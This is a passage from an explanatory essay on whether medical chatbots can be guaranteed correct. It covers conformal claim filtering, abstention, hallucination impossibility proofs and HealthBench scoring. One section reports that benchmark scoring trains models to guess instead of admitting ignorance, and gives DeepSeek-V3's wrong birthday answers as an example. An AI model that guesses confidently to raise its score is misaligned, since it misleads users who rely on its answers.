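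### What the deletions cost

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets. Only 25% to 30% of GPT-4's short biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised this share to about 80% but removed around half of the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, filtering raised the share from 78% to 93% and removed about a quarter of the claims. For competition mathematics, it raised the share by about 15 percentage points and removed about 10% of the claims.

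These are good results for biographies. In an entry on the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the filter removed his date of birth and a claim about award nominations, and the rest was still useful. But medical advice can become dangerous if the filter removes one sentence. Under the bound, an answer is correct if nothing left in it is false, so deleting the warning about the rash can't raise the error rate.

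Scoring by repetition may also put rare warnings at particular risk of deletion, since a model might mention meningitis in only one or two of five answers about fever. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) describes a similar case in mathematics. A model correctly solved a problem in 12 steps using Vieta's formulas, a less common technique. It rarely used them when it solved the problem again, so the steps got low scores and the filter deleted all 12.

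Better scores can recover some of this. Hittesdorf and colleagues trained a scorer that combines repetition with other features of a claim, such as its place in the argument and its consistency with earlier steps. It kept 9 of the 12 steps. A developer can also protect the most important warnings by adding them after the filter has run.

An answer with all its claims removed also counts as correct, because it contains nothing false. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 questions, gives blank answers to 800 and includes a false claim in 90 of the other 200. Its error rate over all questions is 9%, which meets a 10% target, but 45% of the parents who got an answer read something false.

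Calibrated abstention avoids this problem by bounding the error rate among the answers that the system gives. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, define that rate as

$$R(t)=P(E=1\mid U\le t)$$

where $U$ is the model's uncertainty about an answer, $E$ is 1 if the answer is wrong, and $t$ is the highest uncertainty at which the system will still answer. The developer lists $K$ possible values of $t$ in advance. For each one, the developer counts how many labelled answers the system would have given and how many of those were wrong. The observed error rate might be low by luck, so the developer calculates an upper confidence limit for the true rate. The system then uses the largest $t$ whose limit meets the target. Each limit has confidence $1-\delta/K$, so that all $K$ of them hold together with probability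 at least $1-\delta$.

For example, suppose the developer compares 10 cut-offs and wants 95% confidence overall. One cut-off would have let through 1,000 labelled answers, of which 20 were wrong. The exact binomial calculation puts the upper limit at about 3.4%, so this cut-off meets a target of 5%. A simpler formula, Hoeffding's, gives

$$0.02+\sqrt{\frac{\ln 200}{2\times 1000}}\approx 0.071$$

and would reject the same cut-off. If every cut-off fails, the procedure reports that the target is unattainable, which is more useful to a hospital than a chatbot that meets its target with blank answers. (Dong and Shinnou's printed pseudocode uses confidence $1-\delta$ for each limit and takes its cut-offs from the calibration data itself. A developer who copied it would not have the guarantee that their theorem proves.)

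This guarantee is stronger than a bound over all questions, and it also holds, with the stated confidence, for the hospital's one calibration set. It doesn't help the parents who get no answer, so the system still needs a nurse or a helpline to take their questions.

### Averages that hide a dangerous group

Suppose that 50,000 of a million questions describe emergencies and that the chatbot gets half of them wrong, making 25,000 errors. It still meets a 10% target if it makes 75,000 errors on the other 950,000 questions, an error rate of about 7.9%. A parent asking about a child with meningitis would then have a 50% chance of getting a wrong answer, even though the chatbot has a proven average error rate of 10%.

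Real systems show smaller gaps of this kind. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, collected 300 answers on each of eight topics from small open models and set a single threshold for all of them, aiming for 80% of answers to contain no false claims. For Gemma-3 12B, the average over the eight topics was 80.0%, but the figure was 87.7% for films and 65.1% for artworks. More than a third of the answers about artworks therefore contained a false claim, when the target allowed a fifth. In a separate multiple-choice test with another model, a single threshold was too strict for questions on professional medicine and too lenient for questions on clinical knowledge.

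Ideally the guarantee would hold for each question separately. Ye, Pan and Li (2026) note in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* that this is impossible without further assumptions. If a parent's question has never come up before, there are no past cases from which to estimate its error rate.

The simplest way to get a guarantee for each group is to calibrate each group separately, so that labelled emergencies set the threshold for new emergencies. The hospital then needs enough labelled cases in every group, which is hard when a group is rare and the target is strict.

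Rubashevskii and colleagues tried to get similar results without sorting questions into groups. They trained a small network to predict, from a numerical summary of a question's meaning, how strict the threshold should be for similar questions. The software divides each claim's uncertainty score by that prediction and applies one threshold to the results. With Gemma-3 12B, this brought all eight topics to between 78% and 81%. The theorem still covers only the average, so the improvement within each topic is measured but not proven.

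Both versions deleted a lot of correct material to meet a target that still allowed one in five answers to contain a false claim. About 81% of Gemma's correct claims were lost, and on average fewer than five claims per answer remained.

Ye and colleagues prove a bound for groups that the developer can describe with features of the question. If one feature marks emergencies, the bound applies to emergencies separately. Their guarantee is that a set of candidate answers contains at least one correct answer. If the set contains "one spoonful" and "two spoonfuls", a pharmacist could use it, but a parent who doesn't know the dose couldn't tell which answer is correct.

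All the group guarantees depend on the software recognising the group from what the user types. If a parent writes that her daughter is "a bit floppy and not herself" and the software doesn't mark this as an emergency, the guarantee for emergencies doesn't cover the girl. The children who most need protection may be those whose parents don't realise they are describing an emergency.

### When the users change

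If a hospital calibrates its chatbot in summer, exchangeability may fail by December. Suppose 10% of the labelled cases are questions about fever, and the chatbot answers 30% of those and 5% of all other questions incorrectly. Its overall error rate is 7.5%. If fever rises to 40% of questions in winter, the overall rate doubles to 15%, although the chatbot is no worse at answering any particular question.

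A developer who knows about the change can correct for it by multiplying the weight of each labelled fever case by four and the weight of every other case by two-thirds, then recalculating the threshold. Rubashevskii and colleagues mention a more general correction by Lin and colleagues (2026), which gives more weight to past questions that resemble the new ones. Both corrections work only if the past cases include some of the new kind. If parents start asking about a medicine that came out last month, the developer has no labelled cases about it to reweight.

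The behaviour of the chatbot can also change, when its developer retrains it. This is easier to correct because the developer can calculate how likely the old and new versions are to give any particular answer. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from an old version whose risk is acceptable and limit how far the new one can depart from it. The new system gives answer $a$ to question $x$ with a probability proportional to

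$$\min\big(\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid x)\big)$$

A small $\beta$ keeps the system close to the old version, and a large one lets the new version act freely. The method reweights the old labelled cases to estimate the risk at each value of $\beta$, starting with small values and stopping before the estimate exceeds the limit.

Prinster and colleagues tested the method on choosing data for regression models and on designing sequences that mimic problems in biomolecular engineering, where it controlled the rate of unusable designs. They didn't test it on a chatbot. A hospital that rents a commercial model usually can't see the probabilities the method requires.

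They also say that if the questions shift, the developer may have to recalibrate or accept less control over the risk. Statistical monitoring can help detect such shifts. A hospital would therefore have to keep paying clinicians to label new answers for as long as it used the chatbot.

### Who decides what is false

The proof bounds the rate of claims that the labellers would call false. Mohri and Hashimoto point out that the proof works with any source of labels, from medical experts to an automated fact checker. If the labellers overlook false claims in 3% of the filtered answers, a guaranteed limit of 10% could mean a true rate of 13%.

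Labelling is difficult even for general knowledge. Mohri and Hashimoto found many errors in labels that paid crowd workers had made earlier, so they labelled the answers themselves and used Google to check the facts. They treated subjective statements as acceptable. That choice would matter in medicine, where "this is nothing to worry about" could pass as subjective.

Most later studies save money by having software do the labelling. Rubashevskii and colleagues used GPT-4o and checked its labels against human ones on 40 claims. The two sets agreed well (an F1 score of 0.898, where 1 is perfect), and in most disagreements GPT-4o had marked a correct claim as incorrect. Such errors remove useful content rather than making the output less safe. But a check on 40 claims is too small to support a target of 1% or lower.

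In *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) count an answer as correct if a model rates it as similar enough to the reference answer. This seems unsafe for doses, because "give her one spoonful" and "give her two spoonfuls" are very similar sentences.

Supporters can reply that a hospital could pay for better labels. Two clinicians could independently label a few hundred answers, and the hospital could treat a claim as false if either clinician marked it false. This would make the filter stricter and the guarantee more believable, though both clinicians could still share a mistaken belief.

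### Chains of reasoning

Deleting claims one at a time doesn't work well for a mathematics tutor, because each step depends on earlier ones. To solve $3(2x-1)=81$, the tutor might divide by 3 to get $2x-1=27$, add 1 to get $2x=28$, and halve this to get $x=14$. If the filter deletes the first two steps, the remaining line is true, but the pupil can't see where it came from. The tutor might instead make a mistake at the start, subtracting 3 from 81 rather than dividing, and get $2x-1=78$. Its next line, $2x=79$, follows correctly from the wrong one, so an expert who judged each step by itself might accept it.

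Coherent factuality, which Rubin-Toles and colleagues introduced in 2025, extends the bound to such chains. As Hittesdorf and colleagues describe it, the method uses a graph that links each claim to the claims it depends on. A claim counts as correct only if it and everything it depends on are correct. When the filter removes a claim, it also removes whatever depends on that claim. The developer calibrates the threshold on whole graphs, and the bound follows from the same argument about ranks. The pupil then sees a chain with no missing steps, although it may stop before the answer.

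Strict targets leave very few of a solution's claims. Hittesdorf and colleagues tested the method on GPT-5-mini's solutions to 202 competition problems. The solutions averaged 7.3 claims, and 81.2% were entirely correct before any filtering. At a target of 97%, scoring by repetition kept an average of 0.73 claims per problem. Their trained scorer kept 1.76 and came within half a percentage point of the target. At 98% and 99%, it deleted every claim. They attribute this to the small dataset, which had too few solutions with errors to estimate such an extreme threshold reliably.

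On 710 easier problems in reasoning, mathematics, science and general knowledge, the trained scorer met nine of ten targets between 90% and 99%. At 99% it again deleted everything. A tutor that removes three-quarters of mostly correct solutions would be of little use to a pupil, so the method seems better suited to deciding which solutions a teacher should check.

### Results on medical questions

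Prinster and colleagues tested claim filtering on MedLFQA, a collection of medical questions with long reference answers. The chatbot answers came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model several generations old, and GPT-4o had split them into claims. Each claim was labeled by comparison with the reference answer.

This test used a weaker guarantee than Mohri and Hashimoto's because it limited the average share of remaining claims that were false, rather than the share of answers with any false claim. If 10% of claims were false and errors were independent, about 65% of answers with ten claims would contain at least one false claim.

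The share of false claims is also harder to control, because a stricter threshold can raise it. Suppose one of an answer's four remaining claims is false, a share of 25%. If a stricter threshold removes two of the true claims, the share rises to 50%. Prinster and colleagues therefore start with the strictest threshold and loosen it only while the estimated share stays within the target $\alpha$. They prove that the average share is at most $\alpha+K\epsilon$, which can exceed the target. Here $K$ measures how sharply the share can change with the threshold, and $\epsilon$ measures how much the threshold depends on any one labelled case.

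In the test, the share of false claims, averaged over 25 random splits of the data, was at or below the target at every level tried. The method also kept at least as many true claims as the two alternatives, and often many more.

Li and colleagues took 4,000 questions from each of two sets of medical examination questions, MedQA and MedMCQA, and removed the multiple-choice options. They had five open models, with 3 to 14 billion weights, write 20 answers to every question. The guarantee was that a selection from the 20 would contain at least one correct answer. For some questions all 20 were wrong, so no method of selecting among them could succeed. If this happened for 300 of 999 calibration questions, for example, the lowest achievable error rate would be about 30%. The system usually missed target error rates below this limit, and it met or came very close to those above it. Generating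 more answers lowered the limit, but by progressively smaller amounts.

In both medical tests, the calibration and test questions came from random splits of the same dataset, which makes them exchangeable by design. The results therefore show that the methods work when exchangeability, their main assumption, holds, but not how often it holds for questions parents type on their phones.

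## The case that no general guarantee is possible

A guarantee by construction covers tasks that have a rule, and a statistical guarantee covers questions like the ones experts have labelled. Sceptics argue that nobody will ever be able to guarantee much more. They say it is mathematically impossible to guarantee correct answers to whatever a parent or pupil may ask, however good models become. They rely mainly on three proofs, which use different assumptions and different definitions of an error.

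### A truth built to contradict every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a program that takes any question and always returns an answer. They assume that every question $s$ has exactly one correct answer, $f(s)$, and that a single program could compute all of these answers. The model trains on more and more questions paired with their correct answers. They say the model hallucinates if, at every stage of training, it would answer at least one of the infinitely many possible questions wrongly.

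Their proof uses the diagonal argument, which the mathematician Georg Cantor developed to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models in a family, at every stage of their training, as $\hat h_0, \hat h_1, \hat h_2$ and so on, and list all possible questions as $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on. Then define the truth as

$$f(s_i)=\Delta(\hat h_i(s_i))$$

where $\Delta$ is any rule that turns an answer into a different one. In this small example the answers are numbers of spoonfuls, and $\Delta$ adds one.

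| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Constructed truth | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Model 0 gets question 0 wrong, model 1 gets question 1 wrong, and so on through the list. The argument works for any family of models that a program could list, which includes every language model anyone has proposed. A stronger construction makes $f(s_i)$ differ from the answers of all the models up to number $i$. Model $k$ is then wrong on every question from $s_k$ onwards, which is infinitely many. The argument also applies to a family of one, so for any single model there is some $f$ whose correct answers it fails to match. Xu and colleagues conclude that no model can eliminate its own hallucinations by methods such as checking its reasoning step by step.

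But the proof starts with the models and then constructs a ground truth $f$ that contradicts them. The correct paracetamol doses in a formulary don't depend on what chatbots answer. If $f$ is fixed in advance, the theorem doesn't rule out a program that is always right, and such a program must exist because $f$ is computable by assumption.

This is why the abstract says that models will inevitably hallucinate "if used as general problem solvers". A general problem solver has to be correct whichever computable function defines the right answers, including the function constructed to make it fail. A hospital needs correct answers only about the actual world, and usually about a small part of it.

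Xu and colleagues also identify problems whose answers are too long for existing models to produce. For example, a list of every 50-letter string that uses only "a" and "b" would have about $10^{15}$ entries. This limit applies to real models, but multiplying a child's weight by 15 is far too short a task to reach it.

The proof in "Hallucination is Inevitable" does not cover systems that get information about the truth from outside their training examples, such as from a database or programmed guardrails. The paper concludes that, without such aids or human control, language models cannot make safety-critical decisions automatically. That is sensible advice, but calling it a direct corollary seems too strong, because a proof that a model fails on some constructed function doesn't show how often it will get a drug dose wrong.

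Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, accepts the theorems but disputes their assumptions. He objects that real questions and answers have a maximum length, so there are only finitely many, and a training set could in theory contain them all. This is impossible in practice, because with 100,000 possible tokens there are $10^{100}$ strings of just 20 tokens. He also objects that a question can have many correct answers with different wording, and that their definition of hallucination counts "I don't know" as an error.

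### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) derives a minimum error rate, which is more useful to a hospital than a proof that some error exists. The theorem concerns base models, which have been trained on a large body of text but not yet trained further to become chatbots.

It also assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match real frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days she gives a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, in the sense used here, if the statements it produces with a given probability occur, on average, about that often in real text.

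The theorem covers arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from other facts. Suppose the training text has 100 million documents, each stating one such fact, and 20 million of the facts appear exactly once. By a method that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of documents whose fact appears only once, here 20%, estimates the chance that the next document will state a fact that is not in the training text. A calibrated model therefore gives about 20% of its probability to statements that are not in the text. The text doesn't show which of these are true, and false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of the 20% goes to falsehoods.

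The exact bound subtracts three corrections:

$$\text{hallucination rate}\ \ge\ \widehat{MF}-\text{Mis}-\frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta}-\sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $\widehat{MF}$ is the share of facts seen once, $\text{Mis}$ measures how far the model is from calibration, $e^{-s}$ is the largest possible ratio of true statements to false ones, and $n$ is the number of documents. The bound holds with probability $1-\delta$. For 99% confidence and a million falsehoods per fact, the last two corrections are 0.03 and 0.06 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model would then hallucinate in at least 19.9% of its statements of this kind. If its miscalibration were 5 percentage points, the minimum would be 14.9%.

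The correction for falsehoods can also push the bound below zero. A birthday has only 364 wrong answers, so the correction is $300/364$, or 82 percentage points, which is far more than a 20% share of facts seen once. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved a version that handles this case and also allows for questions and "I don't know" answers. With 100 million training examples, a 20% share and perfect calibration, their minimum error rate for birthdays is about 18%. They also show that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate close to the share of facts seen once, so the bound can't be much higher.

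This is the strongest of the three results, but it covers few of the facts a parent needs. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for errors on facts that appear repeatedly in the training text or follow from rules, such as arithmetic. The standard dose of paracetamol per kilogram appears in many leaflets, and multiplying it by a child's weight gives the dose for that child. A side effect that only one case report describes is closer to what the theorem covers. Most published articles also appear in several places, so the theorem doesn't explain why chatbots invent references.

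The framework also defines a fact unusually. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, a fact is anything the source of the training documents could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. If a model trained on a formulary repeated a misprinted dose from it, the framework would count the answer as correct.

Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. Developers give base models further training, which can reduce hallucinations but make the models less calibrated. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, the GPT-4 base model was well calibrated, and further training made it less so. The models parents use have had this further training, and the bound applies to those models only to the extent that they are still calibrated.

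### An auction inside the model

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, asks whether a model can combine the knowledge stored in its different parts without distorting it. He represents the model as an auction. Its components submit bids to influence the answer, and each one receives or pays a transfer that measures its contribution. He wants four properties to hold together:

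- *Truthfulness*: no component can gain by misreporting what it has stored, whatever the others report.
- *Information conservation*: the transfers add up to zero, which he interprets as a ban on confidence that the components did not supply.
- *Participation*: no component with relevant knowledge loses by taking part.
- *Optimality*: the answer is the best one that the available knowledge allows.

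His theorem is that the four can't all hold when knowledge is "contested", which in his main example means that all the components hold some relevant fact in common. A case with two components shows why. Suppose both have stored the maximum number of paracetamol doses a day, and an answer that includes this fact is worth 1. Truthfulness and optimality together force the transfers into a particular form. For the transfers to add up to zero, there must be an amount $a$ that depends only on the second component's report and an amount $b$ that depends only on the first's, and together they must equal the value of the best answer. Writing 1 for a component that reveals the fact and 0 for one that withholds it,

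$$a_0+b_0=0,\quad a_0+b_1=1,\quad a_1+b_0=1,\quad a_1+b_1=1$$

Adding the first and last equations gives 1 as the sum of all four amounts, but adding the middle two gives 2, so no amounts satisfy all four equations. If the components had stored different facts, the right side of the last equation would be 2 and the conflict would disappear.

The theorem still applies in this example, even though both components have stored a true fact and the best answer gives it to the parent. Karpowicz acknowledges that he has proved excess confidence under his accounting rules, not that the answer is false. His result therefore doesn't imply any minimum rate of wrong doses.

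The assumptions are also a poor fit for deployed chatbots. The proof treats components as bidders with separate private knowledge, but the components of a real model share intermediate signals. Karpowicz says the assumption is usually too strong for neural networks. Nobody has established what the transfers correspond to inside a model. He also notes that the transfers can balance if honesty has to be the best strategy only on average, or if a single permitted answer can express the whole relevant truth. A short answer about a dose often meets the second condition.

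Two further versions of the theorem drop the private knowledge. In one, components give probabilities for the next word. Suppose two of them give the correct word probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and the model averages these to 0.7. With the usual penalty of $-\ln p$, the components' average penalty is 0.40 and the model's is 0.36. The theorem counts the difference of 0.04 as excess confidence, even though the word is correct. The other version adds up the scores of a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. This always produces such a gap, but its size depends on how an analyst divides the network into parts, so it reflects that choice more than the answer. Karpowicz reports no tests of the formal results on real models.

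His separate result on evidence is more useful to a hospital. Given an approved body of evidence, software can check, under certain conditions, whether an answer goes beyond what that evidence implies. The logic checker for written policies works this way. An answer that passes can still be false if the evidence is wrong.

### Declining to answer

Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could give the chemical symbol for gold, add 3 and 8, and answer "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate. The bound does not apply to this program because it is not calibrated. It answers "I don't know" far more often than ordinary text does. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

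"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces a base model's errors to the difficulty of telling valid statements from invalid ones. In the paper's test, valid statements and random errors are mixed in equal numbers, and each is classified as valid or invalid by the probability the model gives it. The model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate on this test, minus corrections for calibration and for the number of valid answers. If it misclassifies 10% of the statements, it will make errors at least about 20% of the time when it writes, before subtracting the corrections.

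Some of these errors disappear when the model improves. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and found one. Even a better model can't infer a birthday that its training text never mentioned, but it can answer "I don't know".

Chatbots often guess when they don't know the answer. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They blame the way developers score models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of getting a dose right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and declining earns none. A developer who trains for high scores will therefore get a model that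 guesses.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. At $t=0.9$, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A guess with a 30% chance of being right now averages $0.3-0.7\times 9=-6$ points, while an answer with a 95% chance averages $0.95-0.05\times 9=0.5$. The model scores best by answering only when its chance of being right is above 90%.

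The counterexample refutes the claim that every language model must hallucinate, but few people would call that program a chatbot. Xu and colleagues had already allowed a model to decline any number of questions. They say that once it answers a question outside its training data, some possible truth makes that answer wrong. Bowen Xu adds that refusing everything unfamiliar would make a system useless. Given that $1+1=2$ and $x\times 2=x+x$, it should be able to work out $1\times 2$.

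A useful chatbot therefore has to answer some questions it has not seen, and its safety depends on how well its confidence predicts its errors. Better scoring gives developers a reason to make confidence a better predictor of errors, but they may not succeed. Calibrated abstention at least lets a hospital check the result on labelled cases.

### Rare errors and new questions

Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that a model may be wrong on infinitely many questions but argue that people may almost never ask them. Suppose a model is wrong on every question longer than 20 words, and each extra word halves the chance that a question is that long. The model then has infinitely many wrong answers but gives one only about once in a million questions.

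"Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible" proves that the probability of a hallucination can be made as small as anyone likes, given enough good training data and a suitable algorithm. It attributes the hallucinations that cause trouble in practice to the data or the algorithm rather than to the diagonal argument. This seems right as a reply to Xu and colleagues, whose theorems don't account for how often people ask each question. But a hospital can't use the proof to determine whether its own chatbot had enough good data.

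Bowen Xu objects that the proof assumes a closed world, in which new questions resemble the training data, whereas in an open world they may not. He uses Bertrand Russell's story of a turkey that gets fed at the same time every day and expects to be fed again on the day the farmer kills it. He accepts that developers can correct a model that contradicts its training data, but argues that no amount of past data can guarantee the result when a model has to generalise to something new.

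He says the same of a second model that checks the first, since it will also be given cases unlike any it was trained on. Karpowicz cites a related proof by Karbasi and colleagues that software can't learn to detect hallucinations from correct examples alone, though it can if experts also supply labelled errors.

The open-world argument is sound, but it rules out certainty about unfamiliar questions without showing that errors on them are common. It applies equally to a nurse who meets a new disease, and we don't conclude from it that her advice is usually wrong. The practical problem for a hospital is that parents' questions change in winter, which can undermine a statistical guarantee.

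### What remains possible for the dose

Together, these results rule out a guarantee that one general model will answer every possible question correctly. A guarantee could still be possible for a fixed list of questions, or for a system that may decline to answer.

Suppose a hospital limits its chatbot to single doses of paracetamol for children weighing 8 to 30 kg, in whole kilograms, with two strengths of syrup. A pharmacist can check all 46 cases and list the doses in a table. The software looks up the dose in that table and declines every other question. The diagonal argument doesn't apply, because the table is finite and was finished before anyone asked a question. The bound on facts seen once doesn't apply either, because the software doesn't generate doses in proportion to how often they appear in text. The hospital can therefore promise that every dose the chatbot gives will match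 the table for the weight and strength it used.

The promise becomes weaker if parents type their questions freely, because a model then has to match each message to the list and may get it wrong, as it may with approved answers. Parents can word their questions in endless ways, so no table can include the correct match for every message. The hospital could replace free text with two menus, one for weight and one for strength. Both the questions and the answers would then be fixed in advance, but a parent would have to notice for herself if her question was about something else, such as how soon to repeat the dose.

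Refusing to answer can also do harm. If a parent describes signs of meningitis, a chatbot that replies "I can only answer questions about doses" says nothing false but misses an emergency. The hospital can attach the emergency number to every refusal, but it can't guarantee that the parent will call. If the hospital wants the chatbot to answer "What should I do about her fever?", it has to accept some rate of error and measure it.

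## The case for measured reliability instead of a guarantee

Supporters of measured reliability would judge a chatbot by comparing its errors with the errors in the care people would otherwise get. That care comes with no guarantee either. Nurses sometimes misjudge a rash, and doctors sometimes prescribe the wrong dose. Regulators approve medicines that harm a few patients if trials show that they help enough others.

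The comparison matters most where that care is scarce or poor. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in OECD countries, most of which are rich. In low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already reached the health system. The paper concludes that "the quality, not just the availability of care, is a critical challenge". If a health service waits for a proof of correctness, those patients are left with the care they have now.

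A trial that follows patients also counts harms that a proof can leave out, such as those from a deleted warning or a misread weight.

Supporters of this view mostly show it by running tests and trials, and few argue against proofs in print. OpenAI is the most prominent, and it has a commercial interest in a standard that its products can meet. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) says, "Working with physicians gives us a way to measure progress in health," and compares ChatGPT with doctors. Physicians wrote answers to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians then rated 3,500 answers from these physicians and several models. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, which free users have had since May 2026, above the physicians. It also found that the model missed fewer danger signs and asked for needed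 context more often than the physicians did.

This is a fair test of written answers. It's a weaker test of care, since a doctor would normally look at the child.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

In 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a public test with 5,000 health conversations, each ending in a message for the model to answer. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar Chinese test, 262 physicians worked with OpenAI to write 48,562 criteria for good and bad answers, with a median of 11 per conversation. The paper also reports that language models generated most of HealthBench's conversations.

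Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A second model, GPT-4.1, reads the answer and decides which criteria it meets. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the calculation, which in symbols is

$$s_i=\frac{\sum_j w_{ij}z_{ij}}{\sum_j \max(w_{ij},0)}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the number of points for criterion $j$ in conversation $i$, and $z_{ij}$ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. The denominator is the highest possible total. The model's overall score is the average over all conversations, with a negative average counted as zero.

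Suppose the parent has mentioned a stiff neck and a rash that does not fade, and the physicians have written these criteria:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells her to call an ambulance | 10 |
| Gives a correct dose of paracetamol | 6 |
| Warns that a cold remedy may also contain paracetamol | 5 |
| Advises plenty to drink | 4 |
| Uses plain language | 3 |
| Suggests a cold bath | −6 |

An answer that does everything right except mention the ambulance scores 18 out of 28, or 0.64. "Call an ambulance now" is a much better answer but scores only 13 out of 28, or 0.46. *ClinConsensus* calls this scoring "compensatory" because points earned on one criterion make up for points missed on another. The physicians could prevent this here by adding a 10-point penalty for failing to mention an emergency, which would lower the first answer's score to 0.29. The score's sensitivity to danger therefore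 depends on the physicians' criteria.

A model used as the grader can check thousands of answers against such lists affordably. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other. Nigam Shah, a Stanford professor who works on another set of medical tests, told Fierce Healthcare that grading each answer against physicians' criteria was "a very good way to do such evaluations".

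HealthBench also includes a measure called worst-at-$k$, for users who happen to get one of the model's poorer answers. The tester collects $k$ answers to each question, keeps only the lowest score, and averages these over the $N$ questions:

$$\text{worst-at-}k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\big[\min(s_{i1},\dots,s_{ik})\big]$$

Here $s_{i1}$ to $s_{ik}$ are the scores of the $k$ answers, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over repeated draws.

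Suppose a chatbot's answers about fever score 0.7, except that one in ten misses the emergency and scores 0.2. The average of 0.65 looks fine, but the worst-at-16 score is 0.29 because 16 answers will usually include at least one bad one. If only one answer in 1,000 misses the emergency, the average is 0.70 and the worst-at-16 score is 0.69. The measure therefore detects common inconsistency but barely changes when errors are rare. It also gives no more information than the average when the chatbot gets a question wrong every time, because the worst answer is then as bad as the average one.

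### The latest scores and who measured them

OpenAI now also reports results on HealthBench Professional, a newer test made up of 525 cases in which clinicians ask for help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives scores out of 100, all of which OpenAI measured itself:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (1,000 difficult conversations) | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
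| HealthBench Consensus (the best-validated criteria) | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

These scores are adjusted for length because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. On HealthBench Professional, an answer loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores 19 days after publishing the card because it had misconfigured the original test.

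OpenAI believes that HealthBench is "approaching a noise ceiling" for the best models, so that small differences in score no longer mean much. Independent testers agree. *InclusionMed* (2026), which compared 22 models, used HealthBench Professional instead of HealthBench because HealthBench did not separate the models well enough. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested models on 610 mental health conversations and averaged the verdicts of three grading models. The top five models all scored between 0.61 and 0.63.

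The lack of progress on the Consensus test is more worrying for a parent. That test keeps the criteria with the strongest backing from physicians, and the last three models have all fallen 4 to 5 points short of full marks. The gap might be noise in the grading or the same kind of mistake persisting across models, and we can't tell which from the score.

Results can also depend on who runs the test. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the developers of another medical model, reports a length-adjusted score of 59.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Professional, close to OpenAI's 60.5. But on HealthBench Hard it reports 41.2 for the same model, while OpenAI measured 33.1. The two teams may have used different graders or settings. The gap between their HealthBench Hard scores is more than twice Astra's gain over Sol on that test, so a hospital shouldn't choose between models based on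 a difference of a few points.

*InclusionMed* found that the ten highest-ranked models on HealthBench Professional all scored higher on communicating with patients than on clinical decisions. A parent may therefore get a clear, kind answer that rests on a weaker clinical decision.

Newer tests measure consistency more strictly. *PhysicianBench* (2026) gives a model 100 tasks in a simulated system of patient records, such as looking up results and ordering treatment, and counts a task as solved only if the model passes every checkpoint. GPT-5.5 solved 46.3% of the tasks in a single run, but only 28.0% in all three runs, so about two in five of its successes were on tasks it also failed at least once. A hospital that saw one successful demonstration could easily overestimate how often the model would succeed at the same task.

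### A trial in Kenyan clinics

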